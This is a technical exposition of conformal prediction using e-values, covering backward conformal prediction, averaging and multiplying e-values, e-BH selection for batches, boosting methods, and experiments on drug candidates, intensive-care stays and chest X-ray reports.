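A doctor who can follow up only three diagnoses may have no use for a list of eight, even if it comes with a 95% guarantee. *Backward Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) therefore fixes the size of the set and lets the data determine the level. The method computes a soft-rank e-value for each diagnosis, keeps the three diagnoses with the lowest e-values and sets the level to 1 divided by the fourth-lowest e-value. If that e-value is 25, the level is 4%. In an earlier experiment with images of 62 handwritten characters, Gauthier and colleagues limited the set to five labels, and the level for one image was 7%.

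They use an approximation to turn this into a statement about coverage. If the level varies little from case to case, the expected ratio of error to level is close to the error rate divided by the average level. The error rate is then at most roughly the average level. The user estimates this average by treating each calibration case in turn as the new one and averaging the n resulting levels.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, with a classifier that was right 91.1% of the time. They used sets of one, two or three labels and 100, 1,000 or 5,000 calibration images, and repeated each combination 200 times. The share of sets containing the true label was always higher than 1 minus the average level. The estimates of the average level were close and improved as the calibration set grew.

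The approximation can fail, as the example with a 50% miss rate shows, because the level there varies a lot and is high exactly when E is high. An appendix to the paper gives a bound that avoids it. An error requires α̃E to be at least 1, so

P(error) ≤ 𝔼[α̃E] ≤ √𝔼[α̃²] × √𝔼[E²],

where the second step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. With a large calibration set, the last factor is close to √𝔼[V²]/𝔼[V], which is 1.41 for exponential misfits. A constant level of 5% would then give a bound of about 7%, so avoiding the approximation has a price.

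If the set is always the same size and the cases are independent, the user doesn't need e-values. According to the paper, it is enough to count how often the three best-fitting labels for a calibration case include the true one. E-values are more useful when the allowed size depends on the data. For example, a doctor might accept a longer list for a patient with unusual symptoms.

*E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs* (Dhillon, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) applies data-dependent levels to language models. Earlier methods select a set of a model's responses and keep the probability that the set includes an incorrect one below a chosen tolerance. They rely on p-values, so users who adjust the tolerance after seeing the responses lose the guarantee. The paper instead gives each response an e-value as a measure of incorrectness. Users can then choose the tolerance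 after seeing the responses, and the expected ratio of error to tolerance is still at most 1. The experiments tested whether responses were mathematically correct and whether they satisfied required properties.

*Fuzzy Prediction Sets* proposes reporting the e-values themselves. A fuzzy prediction set gives each label its own level of exclusion, 1/E(y), whereas an ordinary set only includes or excludes it. If three labels have e-values of 0.4, 8 and 50, the second is excluded at the 12.5% level and the third at 2%. A reader who wants a 5% level excludes only the third, and one who accepts 15% excludes the second and third. The main theorem is that the fuzzy set is valid exactly when E is a valid e-value.

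The paper also derives the best fuzzy set, which depends on how much the user values additional evidence. If evidence beyond 1/α has no value, the best e-values are almost all 0 or 1/α, and the result is close to an ordinary prediction set. E-value researchers usually maximize the expected logarithm of E instead, which rewards stronger evidence without limit. That choice suits long sequences of tests in which evidence accumulates, but *Fuzzy Prediction Sets* found in an application to character recognition that it isn't always appropriate for a single prediction.

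### Combining results

The average of e-values from different models or data splits is still an e-value, as it is for different choices of γ. P-values are defined by a limit on the probability of small values, and averaging doesn't preserve that limit.

Suppose p₁ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Let p₂ equal 0.1 − p₁ if p₁ is at most 0.1, and p₁ otherwise. Then p₂ is also uniform, so both are valid p-values. But their average is 0.05 whenever p₁ is at most 0.1, which happens 10% of the time. A test that rejects when the average is at most 0.05 therefore has an error rate of 10%. Vovk cites a result by Ludger Rüschendorf that the error rate is never more than twice the threshold, so doubling the average always gives a valid p-value.

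This matters for cross-conformal prediction, which Vovk introduced to make better use of small datasets. If a clinic with 200 labelled cases trains a model on half of them and calibrates on the rest, the model learns from only 100 cases. With cross-conformal prediction, the clinic splits the cases into five groups of 40. For each group, it trains a model on the other 160 cases and calibrates it on that group. It gets five p-values for each possible label and averages them. Each case helps train four of the models and calibrate the fifth.

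Each p-value is valid by itself, but all five depend on the same 200 cases, so the average needs the correction. To guarantee 90% coverage, the clinic can exclude a label only if the average p-value is at most 5%. If it uses a 10% threshold instead, the guarantee falls to 80%. Alami and colleagues note that coverage without the correction is often close to 90% in practice, but Vovk points to experiments in which coverage fell below that.

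Vovk instead proposes computing an e-value from each group and averaging the e-values. The clinic excludes a label if the average is at least 10, and the 90% guarantee holds without any correction.

This doesn't always produce a smaller set. With all-or-nothing e-values, each group gives a label either 10 or 0, so the average reaches 10 only if all five groups exclude the label. If four of them exclude it, the average is 8 and the label stays. The clinic ends up with every label that at least one group would keep. With soft-rank e-values, a high value in one group can offset a low value in another, but the individual values seldom reach 10.

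Gauthier and colleagues use averaging when experts disagree about the labels of the calibration cases. Averaging one p-value per expert lowers the guarantee from 1 − α to 1 − 2α, but averaging one e-value per expert keeps it at 1 − α.

E-values can also be multiplied if each has expectation at most 1 given the ones before it. Gauthier and colleagues use this for batches that arrive one after another, such as drug trials at a series of hospitals whose patients differ. They want to give each batch a set so that all the sets contain the true values with probability at least 1 − α, without knowing how many batches there will be. At each batch, they exclude any value that would bring the product of the e-values so far to 1/α or more.

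They tested this on characters written by 50 people, treating each writer as a batch, with a target of 85%. If the batches were independent, separate sets with 85% coverage each would all be correct only about 0.03% of the time. The product method achieved 94%. Most of its sets were fairly small, but some listed all 62 characters. When the product gets close to 0, only a very large e-value could bring it back up to 1/α, so the next set has to include almost every character.

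An all-or-nothing e-value gives the tightest set for one prediction, but it is a poor choice for accumulating evidence, because a single 0 makes the product of e-values 0 permanently.

### Lower thresholds

Blier-Wong and Wang's lower thresholds depend on what the user can assume about the distribution of E. A decreasing or single-peaked density halves the threshold, from 10 to 5 at the 10% level. At that level, the threshold drops to 2.56 if the logarithm of P(E ≥ t) is a concave function of t, and to 2.27 if E is log-normal. Some plausible assumptions don't lower it. For example, it stays at 10 if we know only that the logarithm of E has a single-peaked density.

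With exponential misfits and 99 calibration cases, the soft-rank e-value satisfies

P(E ≥ t) = (1 − t/100)⁹⁹

for the true label. The logarithm of this is concave, so the threshold can be 2.56. A label is then out if it fits 2.6 times as badly as the average calibration case, compared with 11 times before, and the error rate rises from almost nothing to 7.7%. This nearly closes the gap to the p-value rule. But the user has to know that the misfits have such a distribution, and one of the main attractions of conformal methods is that they work without this knowledge.

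Ding, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales*, replace the assumption with data. They collect reference e-values from cases where the hypothesis is known to be true, and reject the hypothesis in a new case only if its e-value ranks high enough among them. With 99 reference values and a 10% level, the new e-value has to exceed the 90th-lowest. If the hypothesis is true and the new value is exchangeable with the references, the probability of rejection is at most 10%.

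The proof uses only the rank of the new value, not the fact that its expectation is at most 1. The method is in effect a conformal p-value with E as the score. It also extends to evidence that builds up over time, where the reference value is the highest point each past sequence reached. Ding and colleagues used it to detect watermarks in language model text as the text arrives, and it improved detection without changing the e-values. Unlike the threshold 1/α, the method requires the user to have separate reference data and to decide in advance how long to monitor.

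Lowering the threshold also removes the guarantee for levels chosen after seeing E. Suppose E is exponential with mean 1, so a threshold of 1/(2α) is valid for any fixed level α below 50%. A user who sees E first can reject whenever it exceeds 1 and announce the level 1/(2E). The ratio of error to level is then 2E when the user rejects and 0 otherwise. Its average is 4/e, or about 1.47, which exceeds the guarantee's limit of 1.

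### Conversions that keep the prediction set

Alami and colleagues look for e-values that exclude exactly the same labels as the conformal p-value but are never 0. No single formula can do this for every calibration set, so theirs depends on n and α. It gives a smooth curve that stays at 1/α or more for p-values up to α and then drops steeply. They choose the steepness so that the average e-value over the n + 1 possible p-values is exactly 1.

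This works only if α(n + 1) is greater than 1 and not a whole number. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, there are 100 possible p-values, and their e-values can add up to at most 100. Ten of the p-values are at most 0.1, and each needs an e-value of at least 10. Those ten e-values use up the whole 100, so the others must be 0.

With n = 100, the total is 101. The ten lowest p-values must still account for at least 100 of this, which leaves at most 1 for the other 91, an average of about 0.01 each. With n = 18, only one of the 19 possible p-values is at most 0.1. It must account for at least 10, which leaves up to 9 for the other 18. The conversion therefore adds most to the all-or-nothing e-value when the calibration set is small and α(n + 1) is just below a whole number. As the calibration set grows, the two become the same.

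The converted e-values are never lower than the all-or-nothing ones, so averaging them never produces a larger set. Alami and colleagues use the converted e-values for cross-conformal prediction and also make the threshold random, which has the same effect as Koning's rule of rejecting with probability αE. With all-or-nothing e-values, a label that four out of five groups exclude would then have an 80% chance of being excluded. The random threshold therefore avoids keeping every label that any group keeps.

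In experiments with ten groups, random forest models and a target miss rate of 10%, coverage was about 90% with every conversion, but interval lengths differed greatly.

| Conversion | Abalone data: length | Boston house prices: length |
|---|---|---|
| Set-preserving | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| 1/√p − 1 | 10.2 | 53.7 |
| −log p | 29.1 | 67.2 |
| 2(1 − p) | 32.0 | 59.2 |

They also combined seven different models, each with its own calibration set, at a 5% target miss rate. They took a weighted average of the converted e-values, setting aside some of the calibration data to choose the weights that gave the shortest intervals. On four datasets, averaging the p-values with the correction gave intervals 36% to 95% longer. Its coverage was 98% or 99%, well above the 95% target, while the weighted e-values had 95% or 96%. COLA, a competing method that divides the error allowance among the models' prediction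 sets and keeps only the labels they share, gave almost the same lengths as the weighted e-values, so the gain doesn't come from e-values alone. Choosing the weights also mattered more than the random threshold, which shortened the intervals by at most 3%.

The conversion helps less with multiplying e-values and with choosing the level after seeing the data. With 100 calibration cases and a 10% target, a p-value above 0.1 gives an e-value of about 0.01 on average. Such an e-value no longer reduces a product to zero, but it cuts it about a hundredfold, and a later e-value of 10 still leaves the product at about a tenth of its earlier value.

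## Deciding many cases at once

A hospital usually has a batch of new scans to decide about. The single-case rule limits the expected total loss over the batch, but not the average loss among the scans that pass.

Suppose all four cases in a batch are bad, and their e-values are independent, each equal to 5 with probability 20% and 0 otherwise. At α = 0.2, a case passes if its e-value is 5, so the marginal miss rate is 20%, which the guarantee allows. But every case that passes is bad, so the share of misses among passed cases is 100% if any pass and counts as 0 if none do. At least one passes with probability 1 − 0.8⁴, so the expected share is 59%. With 20 such cases, it would be 99%.

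Bai and Jin limit this share using e-BH, a procedure that Ruodu Wang and Aaditya Ramdas introduced in 2022. It is the e-value version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard 1995 method for testing many hypotheses with p-values.

### The e-BH cut-off

The hospital sorts the m e-values from largest to smallest. It finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least m/(αk), and passes the k cases with the largest e-values. If no k meets the condition, no case passes. The cut-off is m/α if only one case passes and falls to 1/α if they all do. For a batch with one case, the cut-off is the usual 1/α.

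Suppose a batch has e-values of 24, 11, 6 and 1, and the target is 20%. The cut-off is then 4/(0.2k), or 20/k.

| k | k-th largest e-value | Cut-off | Large enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 20 | Yes |
| 2 | 11 | 10 | Yes |
| 3 | 6 | 6.7 | No |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | No |

e-BH passes two cases. The fixed cut-off of 5 would pass three, because an e-value of 6 is enough for a case on its own.

Only the largest successful k matters. If the first e-value were 12 instead of 24, k = 1 would fail, but k = 2 would still succeed and both cases would pass. If the first e-value were 12 and the other three in the batch were 0, neither case would pass.

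### Why the expected share stays within α

Let R be the number of cases that pass. If case j passes, its e-value is at least m/(αR), so αREⱼ/m is at least 1. Therefore

Lⱼψⱼ ≤ αRLⱼEⱼ/m

for every case, since the left side is 0 for cases that don't pass. Dividing by R and adding up the cases gives

ΣLⱼψⱼ / R ≤ (α/m) ΣLⱼEⱼ.

The left side is the average loss per passed case, and R cancels on the right. If no case passes, the average is 0 and the bound still holds. The expected average is therefore at most (α/m) Σ𝔼[LⱼEⱼ], which is at most α if every Eⱼ is a risk-adjusted e-value.

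The last step uses the fact that the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, even when the terms depend on each other. The e-values do depend on each other, because the hospital compares every new case with the same calibration set, and one unusual calibration case can affect them all. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure's error can exceed the target unless its p-values are independent or positively dependent in a certain sense.

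Dependence does affect how much of the allowance e-BH uses. With the four bad cases from the first example, e-BH passes any of them only if all four e-values are 5. If the e-values are independent, that happens with probability 0.2⁴, so the expected share is 0.16%. If the four are always equal, they are all 5 with probability 20%, and the expected share is exactly 20%. The expected share is also 20% if, with probability 20%, one case chosen at random gets an e-value of 20 and the others get 0.

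Lee and Ren, in their work on grouped data, note that some of the separate expectations can exceed 1, as long as their sum is at most m. A user can therefore multiply the e-values by weights fixed in advance that add up to at most m. Zhu and Simeone suggest doing this to give priority to certain patients or drug molecules. In the example, weights of 1, 1, 1.5 and 0.5 would change the e-values to 24, 11, 9 and 0.5, and three cases would pass.

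### An e-value for batches

The single-case e-value works poorly with e-BH. When γ = α, the e-value is usually 0 or only slightly above 1/α, and e-BH accepts an e-value of 1/α only if the whole batch passes. A smaller γ gives larger e-values, but the best choice depends on how many cases will pass. Bai and Jin therefore keep the same ratio and let the threshold depend on the batch.

For new case j and a possible loss ℓ, they estimate the average loss per passed case at threshold t as

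Gⱼ(t; ℓ) = [m/(n + 1)] × (Σᵢ Lᵢ1{s(xᵢ) ≤ t} + ℓ1{s(xₙ₊ⱼ) ≤ t}) / (1 + number of other new cases scoring at most t).

The total loss divided by n + 1 estimates the loss per incoming case. The count in the denominator divided by m estimates the proportion of cases that pass. Let tⱼ(ℓ) be the largest of the n + m observed scores at which Gⱼ is at most γ. The e-value is

Eⱼ = inf over ℓ in [0, 1] of (n + 1)1{s(xₙ₊ⱼ) ≤ tⱼ(ℓ)} / (Σᵢ Lᵢ1{s(xᵢ) ≤ tⱼ(ℓ)} + ℓ1{s(xₙ₊ⱼ) ≤ tⱼ(ℓ)}),

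or 0 if some ℓ leaves no allowed score. If K new cases, including case j, score at most tⱼ(ℓ), the ratio is at least m/(γK). With γ = α, this is the e-BH cut-off for passing K cases.

The 1 in the denominator of Gⱼ counts case j even when its score is above t. If the formula counted case j only when its score was at most t, swapping it with a calibration case could change the threshold. With a constant 1, the threshold at the true loss doesn't depend on the order of the calibration cases and case j. The earlier proof then applies with the other m − 1 new cases held fixed, so 𝔼[LⱼEⱼ] is at most 1 for any γ fixed in advance.

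In the clinic example, three of the 19 calibration cases are bad, at ranks 9, 14 and 17. Four new cases arrive, and the target is 10%. For a plain miss, the clinic needs to consider only ℓ = 1.

| New case falls between | New cases up to here | Bad calibration cases below | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks 2 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 × 1/1 = 20% |
| Ranks 5 and 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 × 1/2 = 10% |
| Ranks 10 and 11 | 3 | 1 | 0.2 × 2/3 = 13.3% |
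| Ranks 15 and 16 | 4 | 2 | 0.2 × 3/4 = 15% |

The first two cases each get an e-value of 20/1 = 20, and the other two get 0. The e-BH cut-off for passing two of four cases is 20, so the first two pass. The single-case rule would also have passed the third.

The estimated share falls from 20% to 10% between the first two rows because each additional new case increases the denominator. A threshold can therefore be acceptable even if a lower one is not. In the single-case method, the estimate could only rise with the threshold, so a running total was enough. e-BH also needs the sizes of the e-values, since its cut-off depends on how many cases pass.

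### Replacing the search over losses

Bai and Jin's algorithm avoids trying every ℓ. For a threshold t at or above case j's score, let K(t) be the number of new cases scoring at most t. The estimated share stays within γ as long as the new loss is at most

ℓ̄(t) = γ(n + 1)K(t)/m − Σᵢ Lᵢ1{s(xᵢ) ≤ t}.

As ℓ rises from 0 to 1, tⱼ(ℓ) moves down through a finite number of observed scores. While it stays at one score, the ratio falls as ℓ rises, so the smallest ratio for that threshold comes from the largest loss that still selects it. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

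1. If case j scores above tⱼ(1), its e-value is 0.
2. If tⱼ(0) and tⱼ(1) are equal, there is only one threshold, and the e-value is the ratio at ℓ = 1.
3. Otherwise, the algorithm takes the thresholds that some ℓ selects, computes the ratio at ℓ̄(t) for each and keeps the smallest.

Sorting the scores takes on the order of (n + m) log(n + m) steps, and the m passes through the sorted list take on the order of (n + m)m, whereas a direct implementation would take cubic time. With 1,000 calibration cases and 100 new ones, the passes cover about 110,000 scores in total.

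The third step can be simplified further. At ℓ = ℓ̄(t) the ratio equals m/(γK(t)), and K(t) never decreases as t rises. The minimum is therefore always at the highest threshold, which gives

Eⱼ = m / (γK(tⱼ(0))).

With γ = α, this reaches the e-BH cut-off only if all K(tⱼ(0)) cases pass. But a new case that scores between the two thresholds may have an e-value of 0, and then the others can't pass either. If the clinic in the example searched over all losses from 0 to 1, tⱼ(0) for the first two cases would be the score at rank 16, and all four new cases would score at or below it. The e-values of the first two cases would drop from 20 to 4/(0.1 × 4) = 10, and no case would pass.

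If γ is slightly below α, case j can pass even if a few of the K cases don't. With α = 10% and γ = 9.5%, for example, 5% of them can fail to pass. Bai and Jin show that, as the calibration set and the batch grow, the best results come from letting γ approach α from below. If γ exceeds α, the proportion of cases that pass tends to zero.

### Comparison with conformal selection

Jin and Candès had already solved the batch problem for losses of 0 or 1. Their method, conformal selection, applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the conformal p-values. The procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m, and passes the k cases with the smallest p-values.

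In the clinic's batch, the p-values are 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, and the cut-offs for k = 1 to 4 are 0.025, 0.05, 0.075 and 0.10. The largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at or below its cut-off is 2, so the same two cases pass as with the e-values for ℓ = 1.

Bai and Jin prove that the two methods always agree if γ = α and the e-value uses only ℓ = 1. Suppose conformal selection passes K cases, including case j. Then exactly those K cases score at or below tⱼ(1), so the e-value of case j is at least m/(αK) and e-BH passes it too. If conformal selection doesn't pass case j, the case scores above tⱼ(1), so its e-value is 0 and e-BH doesn't pass it either.

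The infimum over all of [0, 1] can't exceed the value at ℓ = 1, so a procedure that uses the infimum never selects more cases than conformal selection does. It can select fewer, and in the clinic's batch it selected none. A hospital that only cares about plain misses should therefore use the value at ℓ = 1 or conformal selection.

The e-values become useful when losses are graded. If the calibration cases at ranks 9, 14 and 17 have losses of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, all four new cases get an e-value of 10, which is the cut-off for passing the whole batch. Conformal selection would have to count every positive loss as a full miss, and would still pass only two of the four.

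### The best score for a batch

A score that is best for single decisions can fail badly here. When α limits the average loss per passed case, passing a case whose expected loss is below α allows a riskier one to pass too. Bai and Jin show that with large samples the best score ranks cases by (l(x) − α)/r(x), where l is the expected loss and r the expected reward. If r is the same for every case, this is the same as ranking by expected loss.

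In the earlier example, half of the scans take one minute to read and have a 0.2% chance of a miss, and the other half take three minutes and have a 0.3% chance. The best score for single decisions ranks the long scans first. Now suppose the hospital wants at most 0.22% of the passed scans to be misses. If it starts with the long scans, it can't pass any, because their miss rate is 0.3% and adding every short scan only lowers the rate to 0.25%. The batch score ranks the short scans first, so the hospital can pass all of them and a quarter of the long ones.

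### Boosting with a random divisor

e-BH often leaves much of its allowance unused, as the share of 0.16% in the independent example illustrates. One remedy is to divide the e-values by a random number between 0 and 1 before applying e-BH. The hospital can draw one number for the whole batch or a separate one for each case. Division by such a number only increases e-values, so every case that passed before still passes.

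With e-values of 24, 11, 6 and 1, a target of 20% and one shared divisor U, the third case passes if 6/U is at least 6.7, so U must be at most 0.9. The fourth passes if U is at most 0.2. The hospital therefore passes all four cases with probability 20%, three with probability 70% and two with probability 10%.

The increased values are no longer e-values, because 1/U has an infinite expectation. But Bai and Jin prove that the expected share is still at most α. When each case has its own divisor, they prove this by taking one case at a time and holding all the losses, e-values and other divisors fixed.

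1. Let Rⱼ be the number of cases that would pass if case j had an infinite e-value. Whenever case j does pass, the number passing is exactly Rⱼ.
2. Case j can pass only if Uⱼ ≤ αRⱼEⱼ/m. Since Uⱼ is uniform, this has probability at most αRⱼEⱼ/m.
3. The expected contribution of case j to the share is therefore at most (Lⱼ/Rⱼ) × αRⱼEⱼ/m = αLⱼEⱼ/m, as in the original proof.

When all the e-values are divided by the same U, the ratios U/Eⱼ rise and fall together once the e-values are fixed. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure remains valid under this kind of positive dependence.

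Boosting does nothing for a single case when γ = α, because the case's e-value is either 0 or at least 1/α. In a batch, boosting can pass more cases, but a second run on the same scans could give a different answer.

### Boosting by conditional calibration

*Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (Lee and Ren, 2024) presents a method without deliberate randomness. (This is Junu Lee; Ren's co-author on grouped data is Yonghoon Lee.) The method starts from the fact that e-BH would make the same decisions if each passed case had an e-value of exactly m/(αR) and every other case had 0. These all-or-nothing e-values often have expectations far below 1 under the hypothesis, which leaves room to make them positive more often.

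Suppose m = 4, α = 0.2 and three of the e-values are always 0. The fourth is 0.5/√p, where p is uniform if the hypothesis is true. Its expectation is then 1, but it reaches the required 20 only if p is at most 1/1,600. An e-value that is 20 when p is that small and 0 otherwise has an expectation of only 0.0125. Making it 20 whenever p is at most 0.05 raises the expectation to 1, so the case can pass once the original e-value reaches 2.24 instead of 20.

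In general, the user needs a statistic for each case such that, if the hypothesis for that case is true, the user knows the distribution of all the e-values given the statistic. The method then lowers the requirement as far as it can without making the new e-value's expectation, given the statistic, larger than the original's. The new e-values are valid, and e-BH always passes at least the cases it passed before.

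Lee and Ren apply the method to three kinds of problem, including conformal selection. The user usually has to estimate the conditional expectations by simulation. Lee and Ren account for simulation error with confidence intervals, and the bound on the expected share rises from α to α + α₀, where α₀ is an error allowance chosen by the user. In their simulations with normally distributed data, α₀ was a tenth of α, and boosting recovered much of the power that e-BH loses relative to the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

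### Choosing the level after seeing the candidates

So far the hospital has had to fix α first and accept however many cases pass. Zhu and Simeone's post-hoc conformal selection works the other way round. It sorts the e-values and, for each k, offers the k cases with the largest e-values at the level

α̂ₖ = m / (k × k-th largest e-value).

This is the strictest level at which the k-th e-value reaches the e-BH cut-off for k cases. The user looks at all the options and picks one. For e-values of 24, 11, 6 and 1, the options are:

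| Cases passed | Level | Cases passed × (1 − level) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 0.83 |
| 2 | 18.2% | 1.64 |
| 3 | 22.2% | 2.33 |
| 4 | 100% | 0 |

A hospital that must pass at least half the batch at the lowest possible level would pass two cases. One that wants to maximize the last column, a rough estimate of the number of good cases passed, would pass three.

The exact guarantee is

𝔼[share of misses among passed cases / chosen level] ≤ 1.

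The proof of e-BH shows that, for every k, the share divided by α̂ₖ is at most (1/m) ΣLⱼEⱼ. This bound is the same for all k and has expectation at most 1, so the expected ratio is at most 1 whichever option the user picks. Taking the level from the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure after seeing the p-values gives no such guarantee, since for a batch of one that level would be p itself.

Zhu and Simeone also cap the level at 1, which their proof doesn't cover. Suppose a batch consists of one bad case whose e-value is 2 or 0 with equal probability, and the user always passes it. The capped level is 50% when the e-value is 2 and 100% when it is 0, so the ratio is 2 or 1 and averages 1.5. The guarantee holds if the user reports the uncapped level or passes nothing when that level exceeds 1.

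As with other levels chosen after seeing the data, the expected share can exceed the average level. Assuming independent cases and scores with finite variance, Zhu and Simeone also prove that the probability of the actual share exceeding the reported level by more than any fixed margin tends to zero as both the calibration set and the batch grow.

Zhu and Simeone use soft-rank e-values, which divide a new case's number by the average number over all n + 1 cases and don't depend on a level. In their experiments, a bad calibration case's number is the model's odds that it is good, raised to a chosen power, and a good case's number is almost zero. Suppose 99 calibration cases include ten bad ones, each with even odds. A new case with odds of 4 to 1 gets an e-value of 100 × 4/14, or 29. Cubing the odds raises this to 86. But if one of the ten bad cases had odds of 9 to 1, the e-value would be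 18 without cubing and only 8 with it.

The guarantee also covers graded losses if the user supplies risk-adjusted e-values. Bai and Jin's e-values qualify, but they give the user few finite levels to choose from. In the clinic's batch they were 20, 20, 0 and 0, so passing one case would have a level of 20% and passing two a level of 10%. Passing three or four would have no finite level.

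## How close the realised miss rate comes to the target

All the guarantees so far are upper limits. A rule with an expected loss of 2% meets a 10% target, but the hospital ends up checking many cases it could have passed. The closer the expected loss comes to the target, the more work the rule can save.

### Where the slack comes from

For a single case, the gap between the target and the expected loss has two parts:

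α − 𝔼[Lψ] = α(1 − 𝔼[LE]) + 𝔼[L(αE − ψ)].

The part α(1 − 𝔼[LE]) arises because the new case's loss is unknown. The e-value has to be safe for every possible loss, so 𝔼[LE] can fall below 1. The part 𝔼[L(αE − ψ)] is the slack in Markov's inequality, which appears when a case with a positive loss has an e-value other than 0 or 1/α. This can happen because losses come in steps and may not add up to exactly α(n + 1).

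Two clinics with 19 calibration cases each show the difference. The first has a target of 14% and losses of 0 or 1, with at least two bad cases among the 20. The second has a target of 10% and a loss of 0.5 in every case.

| Losses | Target | 𝔼[LE] | Gap from the unknown loss | Gap from Markov's inequality | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 14% | 1 | 0 | 4 points | 10% |
| Always 0.5 | 10% | 0.75 | 2.5 points | 0 | 7.5% |

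As in the earlier example, the first clinic's limit of 2.8 allows only two bad cases. The second clinic reserves 1 for a new case whose loss is really 0.5. It passes the new case if its score is among the lowest three of the 20. A clinic that knew the loss couldn't exceed 0.5 could pass the case if its score were among the lowest four, and would reach exactly 10%.

Both parts shrink as the calibration set grows, provided that no two cases have the same score. To see this, line up the n + 1 cases by score and treat each one in turn as the new case. A case passes if the losses before it add up to at most α(n + 1) − 1. Now take the first case that fails. The losses before it add up to more than α(n + 1) − 1, and they are exactly the losses of the cases that pass. Each case is equally likely to be the new one, so dividing by n + 1 gives

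α − 1/(n + 1) < 𝔼[Lψ] ≤ α,

as long as there is always enough loss for some case to fail. The expected loss is then within 5 percentage points of the target with 19 calibration cases, within 1 point with 100 and within 0.1 points with 1,000.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a similar result for conformal risk control in general. If the losses can't exceed 1 and the expected loss has no large jumps, the expected loss is at least α − 2/(n + 1). They also construct losses for which the gap between α and the expected loss comes arbitrarily close to 2/(n + 1), so no better bound holds for every loss. In the special case of passing cases below a cut-off, the gap is at most 1/(n + 1).

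If many cases share a score, a gap between the realised miss rate and the target can remain however large n is. Suppose a model sorts scans into five risk groups. Passing the two safest groups gives an expected loss of 6%, and adding the third raises it to 13%. With a 10% target, the hospital has to stop at 6%. Markov's inequality also stays loose for e-values that are spread over many values, such as the soft-rank e-values that made prediction sets several times too large.

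### Simulations with 1,000 calibration cases

Bai and Jin tested their method on simulated data in which they could observe every loss. Each case had 20 features, and its outcome was a nonlinear function of some of them plus noise. They used two such functions and three graded losses: the squared error of a prediction, the size of the outcome if it exceeded a cut-off, and a smooth version of a 0-or-1 loss. They did 100 runs for each target from 5% to 50%, in steps of 5 percentage points, with 1,000 calibration cases and 100 test cases per run.

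The average realised loss for single-case decisions was close to the target in every setting. Bai and Jin compared these decisions with rules that add a safety margin to the average calibration loss and pass cases up to the highest threshold at which the sum is within the target. They took the margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average can stray from its expectation, or from Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a family of rules can fit random noise. These rules also stayed within the target but passed far fewer cases.

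With 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires a margin of about 3.9 percentage points for one threshold chosen in advance, and about 6.2 points to cover 100 thresholds at once. With the larger margin, a hospital with a 5% target could not approve any threshold, even one with no observed misses. The margin in the e-value rule is (1 − α)/n, or about 0.1 points.

The rules with margins aim at a different guarantee from the e-value rule, so the comparison isn't quite like for like. They are meant to keep the expected loss on new cases within the target for most calibration sets, whereas the e-value rule does so on average over calibration sets. Part of their extra caution is needed for that stronger guarantee. Bai and Jin acknowledge this difference and say they expected the baselines to be too conservative. The simulations show how much a hospital can gain if an average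 guarantee is enough, but they don't show that the margins are wasteful for a hospital that needs the guarantee to hold for most calibration sets.

For whole batches, applying plain e-BH to the e-values kept the share of misses among passed cases well below the target. Dividing the e-values by random numbers brought that share close to the target and let more cases pass. Using one divisor for all cases or a separate one for each made little difference. Rules with margins again passed very few cases.

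### The effect of sample size

In a separate experiment, Bai and Jin varied the loss and the size of the calibration set, which had 100, 300 or 1,000 cases. The loss was 1/(1 + e^(τY)), where Y is the outcome and a larger τ makes the loss change more abruptly. With τ = 1, an outcome of 1 gives a loss of 0.27 and an outcome of −1 gives 0.73. With τ = 30, these losses are almost exactly 0 and 1.

For single-case decisions with a 10% target, the realised loss stayed close to the target, and neither n nor τ had a visible effect. This fits the bound above, which allows a gap of at most 1 point even with 100 calibration cases. The experiment could hardly have detected a much smaller gap, because with 10,000 test cases in total and losses near 0 or 1, chance alone moves the average by about 0.3 points or more.

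For batches with a 20% target, the share of misses came closer to the target as n or τ increased. Bai and Jin suggest that the difference from the target comes from the interaction between different cases' e-values in e-BH. The formula for the batch threshold supports this. If K of the m new cases score below a threshold, changing the unknown loss from 0 to 1 raises the estimated share by m/((n + 1)K). With m = 100 and K = 30, the increase is 3.3 percentage points with 100 calibration cases and 0.33 with 1,000. A small calibration set therefore leaves a wider gap between the thresholds for different possible losses, and new cases with scores in this gap can stop e-BH from passing the others.

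### Drug candidates, intensive-care stays and X-ray reports

Bai and Jin also applied the method to three kinds of real data, with 100 random splits in each.

| | Drug candidates | Intensive-care stays | Chest X-ray reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cases | 906 in the main dataset | 10,000 | 600 |
| Training the score | 40% | 3,000 | 200 |
| Calibration | 30% | 1,000 | 100 |
| Test | 30%, then thinned | 1,000 | 200 |
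| Other uses | A subset to estimate correction weights | 5,000 to train the forecasts | 100 to tune the score's inputs |
| Loss | Difficulty of making an inactive compound | Squared error of the forecast | Weighted count of wrong findings |

In the drug application, passing a compound means selecting it for further experiments. An inactive compound's loss is a standard score for how hard it is to synthesize, and an active compound's loss is zero. The researchers made the test set differ from the calibration set by favouring molecules with molecular weights far from 400. They corrected for this shift with statistical weights estimated from a held-out subset of the shifted data. The shift was mild, since a molecule with a molecular weight of 800 was only about 1.5 times as likely to stay in the test set as one with a molecular weight of 400.

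The average loss stayed within the targets, both per incoming compound and per selected compound. Using one random divisor for the whole batch typically selected the most compounds. Three other drug datasets served as further tests.

For the intensive-care data, one random forest predicted each patient's length of stay, and a second estimated the squared error of that prediction. The method passed the predictions with the lowest estimated errors. Realised losses were again close to the targets. Random divisors brought the batch rule's realised loss closer to its target, but the rule relied on about the same number of predictions with or without them.

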